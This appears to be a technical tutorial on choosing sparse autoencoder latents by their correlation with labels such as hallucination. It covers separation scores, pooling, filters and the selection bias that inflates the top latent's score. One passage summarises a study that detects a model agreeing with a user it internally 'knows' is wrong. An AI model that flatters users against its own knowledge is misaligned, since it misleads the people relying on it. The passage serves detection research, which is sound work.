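# Selecting sparse autoencoder latents by their correlation with labels

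## Sparse autoencoder latents and the three claims made about them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that expresses the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent. Many latents activate on text that a person can describe in a few words, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or bugs in computer code, so they appeal to researchers looking for the part of a model behind some property of its output. These researchers often start by collecting passages labelled true or false, running the model on them, and ranking the latents by how differently they behave on the two groups. They tend to give the top-ranked latent a name, such as "the hallucination latent", and to make claims about it that the ranking alone cannot support.

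### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, which later layers use to predict the next token. These vectors have 2,048 to 5,120 entries in the models for which the Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs in *Qwen-Scope*. A model seems to represent many more concepts than that, so each concept cannot have its own entry. SAEs rest on the hypothesis that each concept has a direction in the space of activation vectors, and that only a few of these directions are active at any one token.

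An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into latent activations, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

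Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of latent $i$, $\sigma$ sets weak or negative values to zero, and $\mathbf{d}_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the latent's decoder direction. If only latents 12 and 4,071 are active at some token, with activations 3.0 and 0.5, the reconstruction is $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + 3.0\,\mathbf{d}_{12} + 0.5\,\mathbf{d}_{4071}$. Each latent has two sets of weights, an encoder row that determines when it fires and a decoder column that determines what it adds to the reconstruction. In Gemma Scope, the two start out identical up to scale but can diverge during training.

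Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ under some pressure to keep most latents at zero. Without that pressure, the network could spread every activation over thousands of latents, and no single latent would mean much. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the summed size of the latent activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead keep only the $k$ largest activations at each token, a rule known as TopK. They point out that the L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that remain nonzero. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and the penalty counts the latents that exceed their thresholds, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. None of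 these training methods uses labels, so any connection between a latent and truth or falsehood has to be established after training.

The main Gemma Scope releases have about 16,000, 65,000 or 131,000 latents per SAE, and a few have about a million. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at each token. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, has 34 million latents, though roughly 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Someone who ranks latents against a few thousand labelled examples is therefore choosing among far more latents than examples.

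The sum never quite equals the original activation vector, and the difference $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is called the SAE error. This error can substantially worsen the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The error also has structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict about half of the error vector from the activation vector, which suggests that the SAE has mostly failed to learn whole subspaces.

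The share of variance explained, the usual fidelity score, can be high even when an SAE misses much of the variance outside one dominant direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside it. A concept whose direction falls in the missing part may have no latent of its own, but ranking latents by their correlation with the concept's label will still produce a top-ranked latent.

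### Spans, labels and the things measured on them

Research on hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements, provides a good example of labelled text. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had language models write long answers containing many names, dates and citations. A second model with web search then marked and checked each item. Each marked stretch of text, such as "BlackBerry Curve 8330", is a span, and the verdict on it, supported or hallucinated, is its label. The concept is the property the label is meant to mark, which here is whether the model made the item up.

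The automatic labels are sometimes wrong about what is hallucinated, so a detector that matched them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. A human annotator who rechecked 50 spans agreed with the automatic label on 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the pipeline caught about 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unaltered items. They also counted a verdict of "insufficient information" as hallucinated, so a true detail about someone with no web presence can be labeled hallucinated.

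A span usually covers several tokens, and a latent has an activation at each. Pooling reduces these activations to one number. If a latent's activations over a four-token span are 0, 0, 0.3 and 4.1, max-pooling gives 4.1 and averaging gives 1.1. Obeso and colleagues max-pool their own detector's scores because often only part of a span is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong.

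Once each span has a single number, we can measure how well the numbers separate the classes. Later sections use several separation scores, most often the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen span of one class scores above a randomly chosen span of the other, with ties counting half. Suppose two hallucinated spans score 4.1 and 2.0 and two supported spans score 3.0 and 0.5. The hallucinated span scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

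The natural alternative to a single latent is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels on the full activation vector. It learns a weight for every entry of the vector and outputs, for instance, the probability that a token belongs to a hallucinated item. Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.87 with such a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. Labels shape the direction a probe uses, whereas with an SAE they only select among existing directions. A probe can also use parts of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture.

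Everything described so far is observational, whereas ablation and steering change the activation while the model runs. Ablating a latent means setting it to zero, or to a reference value such as its average, and seeing how the output changes. Zeroing subtracts $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the activation vector. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a form of zeroing that leaves the SAE error in place. Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction, replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$. With a latent for Chinese text, a negative $\alpha$ might keep an English answer from slipping into Chinese. Zero-ablation has no effect at tokens where the latent is already zero, while steering changes the activation wherever it is applied.

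### Three claims about one latent

Someone who reports a hallucination latent may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The predictive claim is that the latent's pooled activation separates the two labels on new spans. Testing it requires labelled spans that were not used to choose the latent. The claim is about the label, not the concept, and applies only to the kind of text the spans came from.

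The tracking claim is that the latent fires when the concept is present, even if the wording changes, and does not fire when only the concept's usual cues are present. A latent can meet either condition without meeting the other. Templeton and colleagues tested the second condition, which they call specificity, by having a language model rate how well the text at each activation fitted the proposed description. They found the first, sensitivity, harder to test because it is hard to gather text about a concept without bias.

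Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, got around this by showing a language model 15 excerpts on which a latent fires, asking for ten new texts of the same kind, and counting how many made the latent fire. In a million-latent Gemma Scope SAE, of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor new texts do not seem to explain these failures, since human raters judged the texts that failed to trigger a latent to be nearly as similar to the original excerpts as other real excerpts that did trigger it. So a small minority of latents that appear to have a clear meaning fail to fire on much of the text that fits it. The proportion could be higher across the whole SAE, because Tian and colleagues had to discard most latents before testing, some for firing too rarely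 and others for failing to fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

The causal claim is that changing the latent changes the model's output in the way the label suggests. Ablating a hallucination latent should make the model invent less, and steering it upwards should make it invent more. Templeton and colleagues found that their code-error latent fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose. They noted that this showed only that the latent responds to bugs, and they ran separate steering experiments to test its effect on the model's behaviour.

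One reason to keep the claims separate is that they depend on different weights in the SAE. Prediction and tracking concern when the latent fires, which the encoder determines, while steering uses only the decoder direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs on a toy model whose true features are known, points out that a latent's decoder direction can match the right feature even if the encoder never activates the latent when that feature is present. Steering along such a direction might work very well even though the latent would be useless for detecting the feature.

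Researchers nevertheless commonly move straight from the predictive claim to the causal one. *Qwen-Scope* describes the standard method for finding latents to steer, which is to collect one group of examples with the property and one without, compare each latent's average activation across the groups, and take the latents with the largest differences as candidates. Guo and colleagues write that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional". Some work checks the claims one at a time. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics model, tests association, then selectivity, and only then causal relevance, with latents of similar firing rate as controls.

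### A latent that fires on rare surnames

A hypothetical example shows how much the claims can differ. A language model writes short biographies, and annotators label 1,000 spans as invented or supported. Each span gives a person's name and one fact, such as "Edith Varnholme, who studied in Leiden". The model invents more facts about obscure people because its training data contains little about them, and obscure people in this set tend to have rare surnames. A rare surname appears in 400 of the 500 invented spans but only 50 of the 500 supported ones. One latent fires on rare surnames, always at the same strength, and on nothing else.

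That latent will do well in a ranking because it fires on 80% of the invented spans and 10% of the supported ones. In a random pair of one invented and one supported span, the invented span scores strictly higher with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the two tie with probability 0.26. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. A fresh batch of biographies, written and labelled in the same way, will also give about 0.85, so the predictive claim is true.

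The tracking claim is false. The latent doesn't fire on "Albert Einstein, who studied in Madrid", although that detail is invented. It fires on the statement that Edith Varnholme studied in Leiden even if she really did. If her name is replaced with "the botanist" and the university is invented, the latent doesn't fire. Splitting the labelled set by surname shows the same problem. The latent fires on all 450 spans with a rare surname and on none of the other 550, so the AUROC within each group is exactly 0.5. The overall AUROC of 0.85 comes entirely from the unequal mix of surnames in the two classes.

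For the causal claim, suppose the model picks a university based on the person's century, country and profession. Ablating the surname latent may then garble the spelling of "Varnholme", but the model will still name a university she never attended. Steering the latent upwards in a passage about Einstein may fill it with unusual names without changing the facts.

A latent associated with obscure names can strongly affect a model's behavior. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that separate the names of players, films, cities and songs that Gemma 2 answers questions about correctly from names about which it gets everything wrong. Some did so across all four kinds of name. Steering with the latent for unknown names made the chat version of the smaller model refuse almost every question, whereas someone who knew only that the latent predicts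 wrong answers would have expected more wrong answers.

Which of the claims must hold depends on how the latent is used. A monitor only has to flag suspect spans for a second look, so it needs the predictive claim to hold on the text it is run on. The surname latent would work for biographies like those in the labelled set, but its accuracy would drop to chance if the people in question all became famous. Evidence for the tracking claim gives a monitor some protection against such a shift. An explanation such as "the model invented this because it was in such-and-such a state" needs the tracking claim to justify the description of the state and the causal claim to justify the "because". An edit to the model's behaviour depends mainly on the causal claim, but tracking matters for side effects. Ablation acts wherever the latent fires, so removing the surname latent would also disturb every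 true sentence about Edith Varnholme.

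## How latents are ranked against labelled spans

To rank latents against labels, a researcher first labels the spans, then runs the model over the text, records every latent's activation at each span's tokens, and pools these activations into one number per latent for each span. The researcher then computes a separation score for each latent, discards latents that fail certain filters, and keeps the best one or the best $k$. This procedure is older than SAEs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) ranked individual neurons of language models in much the same way, to find ones that respond to French text, Python code or people's occupations. Each step involves a choice that can change which latent ranks first.

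### Labelling the spans

Obeso and colleagues built their hallucination data from 2,280 existing fact-seeking prompts and about ten times as many new ones, which covered research topics, famous people, citations and court cases. They asked for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible, so the answers contained many details to check and many errors. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked and checked the entities in the answers.

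The labelled spans are entities rather than whole claims because an entity occupies a definite run of tokens. Claim-checking systems usually rewrite each claim as a separate sentence, which breaks the link to the tokens where latents fire. But some errors contain no false entity. In "Einstein studied in Madrid", both the man and the city are real. The annotating model sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, so false spans may be longer than true ones.

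The labels are good enough to train a useful detector. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they differ. They reached 0.90 by also training low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe detected 65% of the hallucinated ones, the version with adapters 72%, and semantic entropy 39%. Anyone who selects a latent from these spans can compare it with these figures.

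The choice of false spans matters as much as the choice of true ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a neuron that detects politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians', a neuron for political content in general will score as well as one for politicians. If the other examples are random tokens, a neuron for people in general will also score well. Dropping ambiguous cases affects the scores too. When Ferrando and colleagues sorted names into known and unknown, they discarded those about which the model got exactly one fact right. This makes the two classes more distinct, but a latent that separates them may do worse on the full range of names.

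### Reading and pooling the activations

The researcher runs the model over the whole text, because a latent's activation at a token depends on what came before it, and then chooses which tokens to read activations from. Ferrando and colleagues used only the last token of each name, because earlier studies of factual recall had found that models gather information about a name there. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) had labels for whole answers, so they took each latent's maximum activation over every token of the answer.

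Xiong and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for taking the maximum. Suppose a latent fires independently at each of a span's $T$ tokens, with probability $p_1$ per token in false spans and $p_0$ in true ones, and the strength of a firing does not depend on the label. If the latent is so rare that it probably won't fire even once in a span, the information that its maximum carries about the label is approximately

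$$I \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T\,(p_1-p_0)^2}{\bar p}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of false spans and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_1$ and $p_0$. Longer spans help because every extra token is another chance to fire.

The approximation fails for latents that fire often. For example, a latent that fires on 10% of tokens in false spans and 5% in true ones fires at least once in 34% of four-token false spans and 19% of four-token true ones, which is a usable difference. In 100-token answers, it fires at least once in more than 99% of both classes, so only the size of its maximum activation can separate them.

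Max-pooling is also sensitive to span length. A latent that fires on 5% of tokens regardless of the label will fire in about 10% of two-token spans and 26% of six-token spans. If false spans tend to be longer, this latent will seem to detect falsehood. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, chose the maximum partly to reduce sensitivity to length. The maximum is less sensitive to length than the sum of the activations, but more sensitive than their mean. However, averaging dilutes a single strong activation in a long span.

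### Scores that take one latent at a time

Write $a_i(s)$ for the pooled activation of latent $i$ on span $s$, and treat "false" as the class to detect. The simplest score ignores the strength of the activation and compares how often the latent fires. Ferrando and colleagues used this score on known and unknown names. For false and true spans it is

$$s_i = f_i^{\text{false}} - f_i^{\text{true}}$$

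where $f_i^{\text{false}}$ is the fraction of false spans on which $a_i(s) > 0$. Latents that cover much of the false class do well on it. A latent that fires on 4% of the false spans and on no true ones can score only 0.04, however reliable it is.

Dividing the two frequencies instead of subtracting them reverses this tendency. The ratio $f_i^{\text{false}}/f_i^{\text{true}}$ is highest for latents that almost never fire on true spans, even if they rarely fire at all. It is also unstable. With classes of equal size, a latent that fires on four false spans has a ratio of 4 if it fires on one true span and an infinite ratio if it fires on none.

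Scores based on averages take strength into account. The plain difference in means, $\bar a_i^{\text{false}} - \bar a_i^{\text{true}}$, is the one that Gurnee and colleagues recommend when speed matters most. Its weakness is that latents with large activations get large differences, even when their activations vary just as widely within each class. Cohen's $d$ corrects for this by dividing by the typical spread within the classes:

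$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\text{false}} - \bar a_i^{\text{true}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_F-1)\,s_F^2 + (n_T-1)\,s_T^2}{n_F+n_T-2}}$$

Here $n_F$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of false and true spans, and $s_F$ and $s_T$ are the latent's standard deviations on them. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ma and colleagues used $d$ to pick 100 candidate latents for reasoning.

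The Pearson correlation measures how closely the activation follows a label $y$ coded as 1 for false and 0 for true:

$$r_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a_i, y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(a_i)\operatorname{Var}(y)}}$$

Computing the correlation takes little computation or memory, even for a large SAE. In *CorrSteer*, a method for choosing latents to steer, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) keep a few running sums for each latent and update them after each batch of text, so they never have to store the activations. They warn that a correlated latent may reflect a spurious association rather than a cause.

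Some of these scores are less different than they look. With a fixed set of spans and a two-valued label, the correlation can be rewritten as

$$r_i = \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\;\frac{\bar a_i^{\text{false}} - \bar a_i^{\text{true}}}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the latent's standard deviation over all the spans. The square root is the same for every latent, so ranking by $r$ is the same as ranking by the difference in means after standardising each latent. Cohen's $d$ always rises when $r$ rises, so it gives the same order too. Someone who ranks by $d$ and then confirms the winner with $r$ has therefore checked nothing new. Ma and colleagues made a more informative check by repeating their analysis with AUROC and the ratio of firing frequencies, and got consistent results.

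AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values cannot dominate it:

$$\text{AUROC}_i = P\big(a_i(F) > a_i(T)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(a_i(F) = a_i(T)\big)$$

where $F$ is a random false span and $T$ a random true one. Most latents are zero on most spans, so many of the pairs are ties. If firing counts only as yes or no, AUROC reduces to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(f_i^{\text{false}} - f_i^{\text{true}})$ and ranks latents exactly as the difference in firing frequency does.

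Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Xiong and colleagues estimate it by sorting the max-pooled activations into bins $b$:

$$I_i = \sum_{b}\sum_{y} p(b,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(b,y)}{p(b)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information can detect patterns that correlation misses, such as when a latent is moderately active on false spans and either silent or very active on true ones. But it has no sign, so a latent that is more active on true spans can score as high as one that is more active on false spans, and the researcher has to check the direction separately.

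### Scores from a classifier fitted to all latents

All of these scores treat each latent as if the others did not exist. An alternative is to fit one classifier to many latents at once and rank them by the size of their coefficients. The usual choice is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which minimises

$$-\sum_s \log p(y_s \mid \mathbf{z}_s) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad p(y=1\mid \mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \tilde{\mathbf{z}} + b)$$

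Here $\mathbf{z}_s$ holds the latent activations for span $s$, $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ is their standardised version, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a number into a probability. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents in the classifier. If $\lambda$ starts high and gradually falls, the latent most strongly correlated with the label, positively or negatively, enters first. Later latents enter according to what they add to those already present. If two latents fire on nearly the same spans, one may get almost all the weight, and a slightly different sample can change which one does.

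Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, used this classifier to build a "truth direction". They took questions that came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and asked the model about each answer in turn whether the claim was factually correct. They recorded all the latents at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer yes or no. They then fitted the classifier on 80% of these prompts, with true claims labelled 1, and scaled its coefficients to unit length:

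$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|_2}$$

Multiplying $\mathbf{v}_{\text{truth}}$ by a new set of standardised latent activations gives a truth score. The direction is therefore a weighted combination of latents, not a single truth latent.

Shiromani and colleagues wanted to detect when a model agrees with a user whom it "knows" to be wrong. In a second set of prompts, a user asserted the wrong answer, and the model had to explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They averaged the latents over the model's reply and computed the truth score of that average. They then standardised this score and the score for the neutral question, and subtracted the first from the second. The difference predicted agreement with the user with an AUROC of 0.73 on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, 0.59 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 on Qwen3-1.7B. For the Qwen model, the 5th to 95th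 percentile range of resampled results was 0.49 to 0.61, which includes chance. A truth direction learned from yes-or-no questions thus carried over only weakly to free-form explanations in two of the three models. Shiromani and colleagues caution that a probe trained on one prompt template may capture correlations specific to it.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, tried to make coefficient rankings more stable when looking for latents related to labels such as the civility of remarks at city council meetings. They took the 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 latents with the largest standardised difference in means and fitted an L1-penalised classifier to each set. They then ranked each latent by its median position across the fits, which they call persistence, because the coefficients are biased and depend on how many latents go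 into the fit. A latent that comes first in two of the five fits and fiftieth in the other three has a median position of 50, so it ranks below one that comes fifth every time.

Requiring persistence makes it less likely that a latent is chosen because of the details of one fit, but it doesn't correct for flaws in the labelled texts, because every fit uses the same texts. If uncivil speakers in the dataset mostly talk about housing, a housing latent may be very persistent. Feldman and colleagues chose their final latents by hand from those that were both persistent and clearly related to the subject, according to the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents.

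### Filtering and choosing how many to keep

The scores only compare false spans with true ones, so they don't measure how a latent behaves in the rest of the text. A latent could fire on half of all tokens and still have a large difference in mean activation between the two classes. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* did not count the latent with the largest difference as a detector of the concept, because it was active too widely to be selective. To remove such dense latents, Ferrando and colleagues excluded any that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text.

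Near-dead latents cause the opposite problem. Suppose a latent fires on three spans out of 1,000, all of them false. With equal classes, this happens by chance about one time in eight, yet the latent's firing ratio is infinite. The neutrino study excluded several high-scoring candidates because their firing rates were negligible. Feldman and colleagues removed latents whose activations never varied, along with any that fired on more than 1% of the training data or 70% of the corpus. They also removed latents whose Neuronpedia descriptions contained words such as "punctuation", "code" or "math". This description filter makes sense for a study of civility, but it could remove the right latent in a study of invented program functions or wrong sums.

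A further safeguard is to score each latent separately on several subgroups and keep its worst result. Ferrando and colleagues did this for players, films, songs and cities, choosing the latent for unknown names by

$$\arg\max_{i}\;\min_{t}\; s_{i}^{\text{unknown},\,t}$$

where $t$ runs over the four types of name and $i$ over the latents of every layer. Compare a latent that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth with one that scores 0.6 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.6, but its minimum is only 0.1, so the second wins. The neutrino study did something similar by recording each latent's lowest AUROC across several comparisons that matched the classes on nuisance variables. This approach can catch only the differences that someone thought to divide the data by. The surname latent from the earlier example would score zero within groups split by surname,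 but it might do well within groups split by profession.

Finally, the researcher must decide how many latents to keep. Cho and colleagues tested both a single latent for the whole model and one latent per layer. Finding the best set of $k$ latents means searching many combinations, since an SAE with 16,384 latents has more than 134 million pairs. Most researchers therefore score latents one at a time and take the top $k$, even though several of them may duplicate each other. Gurnee and colleagues then train a new classifier on the chosen neurons, which can give redundant ones little weight.

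This shortcut seems to make classifiers only slightly worse. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares ways of selecting latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of target items that are flagged). On synthetic data, taking the latents with the highest individual F1 came close to an exhaustive search, but needed more latents to reach its best result. The number of latents also matters. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), classifiers using the 10 to 50 latents with the largest difference in means reached F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80, while classifiers using every latent reached 0.85 to 0.90. However, the small sets had better average performance and varied less.

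Falsehood may be especially unlikely to be represented by a single unit. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a dedicated falsehood neuron using true and false completions of factual statements, and found that small sets of neurons performed badly. Accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. Ranking the neurons by their correlation with falsehood would still have produced a top neuron. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that even the larger classifier was detecting unexpected completions rather than falsehood. They studied neurons in models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so an SAE might still contain a more concentrated signal.

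### Two latents and two winners

Suppose a researcher has 100 true and 100 false spans. Latent A fires on 40 of the false spans and 2 of the true ones. Latent B fires on 90 of the false spans and 45 of the true ones. Treating each latent as simply firing or not firing gives these scores:

| Score | Latent A | Latent B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in firing frequency | 0.38 | 0.45 | B |
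| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.725 | B |
| Pearson correlation | 0.47 | 0.48 | B |
| Cohen's $d$ | 1.05 | 1.09 | B |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.77 | B |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.185 | 0.179 | A |
| Ratio of firing frequencies | 20 | 2 | A |

B has a higher AUROC than A because it fires on so many of the false spans. A's AUROC is ½ + ½(0.40 − 0.02) = 0.69, and B's is ½ + ½(0.90 − 0.45) = 0.725. B also fires on 45 true spans, which lowers its score, but not enough to offset the 50 more false spans it fires on than A.

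Mutual information gives more weight to near-certainty. With equal classes, the label starts with one bit of uncertainty. When A fires, 40 of the 42 spans are false, so only 0.28 bits remain. When A is silent, 60 of the 158 spans are false, which leaves 0.96 bits. Weighting these by how often each case occurs gives an average of 0.815 bits, so A reduces the uncertainty by 0.185 bits. When B fires, a third of the spans are true, and 0.92 bits remain. B is more informative when silent, because 55 of those 65 spans are true, but its average reduction is still only 0.179 bits.

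Some of these margins are tiny. If B fired on 47 true spans instead of 45, its correlation would fall to 0.463, and A would rank first with 0.467. Human annotators disagreed with about one in six of Obeso and colleagues' automatic labels, so labelling errors in data like this could easily shift the count by two spans.

Class balance can also change which latent ranks higher. Suppose both latents fire at the same rates on false and true spans as before, but the dataset now has 100 false spans and 900 true ones. A fires on 40 false and 18 true spans, and B on 90 false and 405 true ones. Their AUROCs don't change, so B still has the higher one, but A's correlation is now 0.49 and B's is 0.27. A researcher who ranked latents by correlation would therefore pick B as the hallucination latent in the balanced dataset and A in the unbalanced one.

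These numbers don't justify calling either A or B "the" hallucination latent. A misses 60 of the 100 false spans, so it cannot represent hallucination as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high precision with low recall may mean a neuron responds to something narrower than the target, such as French nouns when the target is French text. A might respond only to invented citations, for example. They read low precision with high recall, as in B, as a sign of a broader property or a mixture of unrelated ones. B might fire on any detail about an obscure subject, true or false.

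Each latent could still be useful for prediction. In the balanced set, 95% of the spans A fires on are false, so it suits a monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm. B misses only 10 of the false spans, so it suits a first screening before a more careful check. An accurate description of the selected latent would be "the latent with the highest mutual information with the hallucination label on this balanced set of 200 spans". The description would also give the latent's firing frequencies in each class, so that readers can calculate how it would have ranked on most of the other scores.

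## Why the top-ranked latent looks better than it is

The top-ranked latent's score is too high because it is measured on the same spans used to choose the latent. The labelled spans are only a sample, so each latent's measured separation is partly luck, and the latent that ranks first among thousands has usually benefited from luck more than most. If a researcher ranks 16,384 latents by AUROC on 100 false and 100 true spans, and none of the latents is related to the label, the best one will still score about 0.66.

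### How high a useless latent can score

A latent unrelated to the label has a true AUROC of 0.5, but its measured AUROC varies from sample to sample. With $n_1$ false and $n_0$ true spans, the measured value is an average over $n_1 n_0$ pairs. Each pair counts as 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4.

The pairs are not independent, because a false span that beats one true span probably has a high activation and will probably beat the next one too. The chance that it beats both is the chance that it is the highest of three, which is 1/3 rather than 1/4. Two pairs that share a span therefore have a covariance of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

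$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{AUROC}) = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\left[\frac14 + \frac{n_0-1}{12} + \frac{n_1-1}{12}\right] = \frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}$$

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, or 0.041 with 100 spans in each class. Someone who picked one useless latent in advance would usually measure an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58.

A ranking picks the highest of many such measurements. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, uses a standard approximation for the average maximum of $M$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

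$$E_M \approx c - \frac{\ln(4\pi \ln M)}{2c} + \frac{0.577}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\ln M}$$

For 16,384 draws this is 4.41 − 0.55 + 0.13 = 3.99. The best useless latent should therefore score about four standard deviations above 0.5:

| Spans per class | Standard deviation of one useless latent | Expected best of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.082 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.55 |

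With 25 spans per class, the best useless latent scores almost as high as Obeso and colleagues' linear probe, which reached 0.87.

A top-ranked latent that is unrelated to the label falls back to 0.5 on average on new spans. Nikolopoulos simulated the same effect with trading strategies in a market with no pattern, measuring performance in standard errors and ignoring its sign. Testing more strategies raised the winner's average score from 1.90 for the best of 10 to 3.48 for the best of 1,000. On fresh data, both winners averaged about 0.8, the same as a strategy picked at random.

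### What changes the figure

These figures assume that AUROC is normally distributed, that the latents are independent, that no two activations tie, and that the researcher only looks for latents that are more active on false spans. The normal approximation has little effect on the figures with 100 or more spans per class. With 25 spans per class, the true distribution has slightly thinner tails, so the expected best score is closer to 0.82 than 0.83.

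Correlation between latents lowers the figure, because near-duplicates share their luck. Nikolopoulos measures this with an effective number of candidates,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the scores of candidates $i$ and $j$. In another simulation, 500 strategies fell into ten groups of near-identical ones, and the winner averaged 1.90, just like the best of ten independent strategies. The expected maximum grows so slowly, however, that moderate correlation makes little difference. If 16,384 latents behaved like 1,000 independent ones, the best useless latent would still score about 0.63 with 100 spans per class.

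Ties matter more, because a pair of zeros counts as exactly half whatever the labels are and so adds no luck. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of the spans, its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1-(1-p)^3}$$

which is 0.38 when $p$ is 5%. With 100 spans per class, the normal approximation would then put the best of 16,384 such latents at 0.56. Even that is slightly too high. A latent that fires on 10 of the 200 spans cannot score above 0.55, which it reaches when all ten are false.

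Sparse latents are thus less of a problem for AUROC but a serious one for the ratio of firing frequencies. A useless latent that fires on 10 of the 200 spans has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of firing only on false ones. Among 16,384 such latents, about 13 would do so, and they would rank above every latent that fires on even one true span.

In a real SAE, then, the useless latents with the highest AUROCs will mostly be ones that fire often. If 500 useless latents each fire on half the spans, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.62 by luck. Filters that remove dense latents, like the one Ferrando and colleagues used, also remove some of this inflation. Taking each latent's maximum over a whole answer brings the inflation back, because many more latents fire at least once in a long text.

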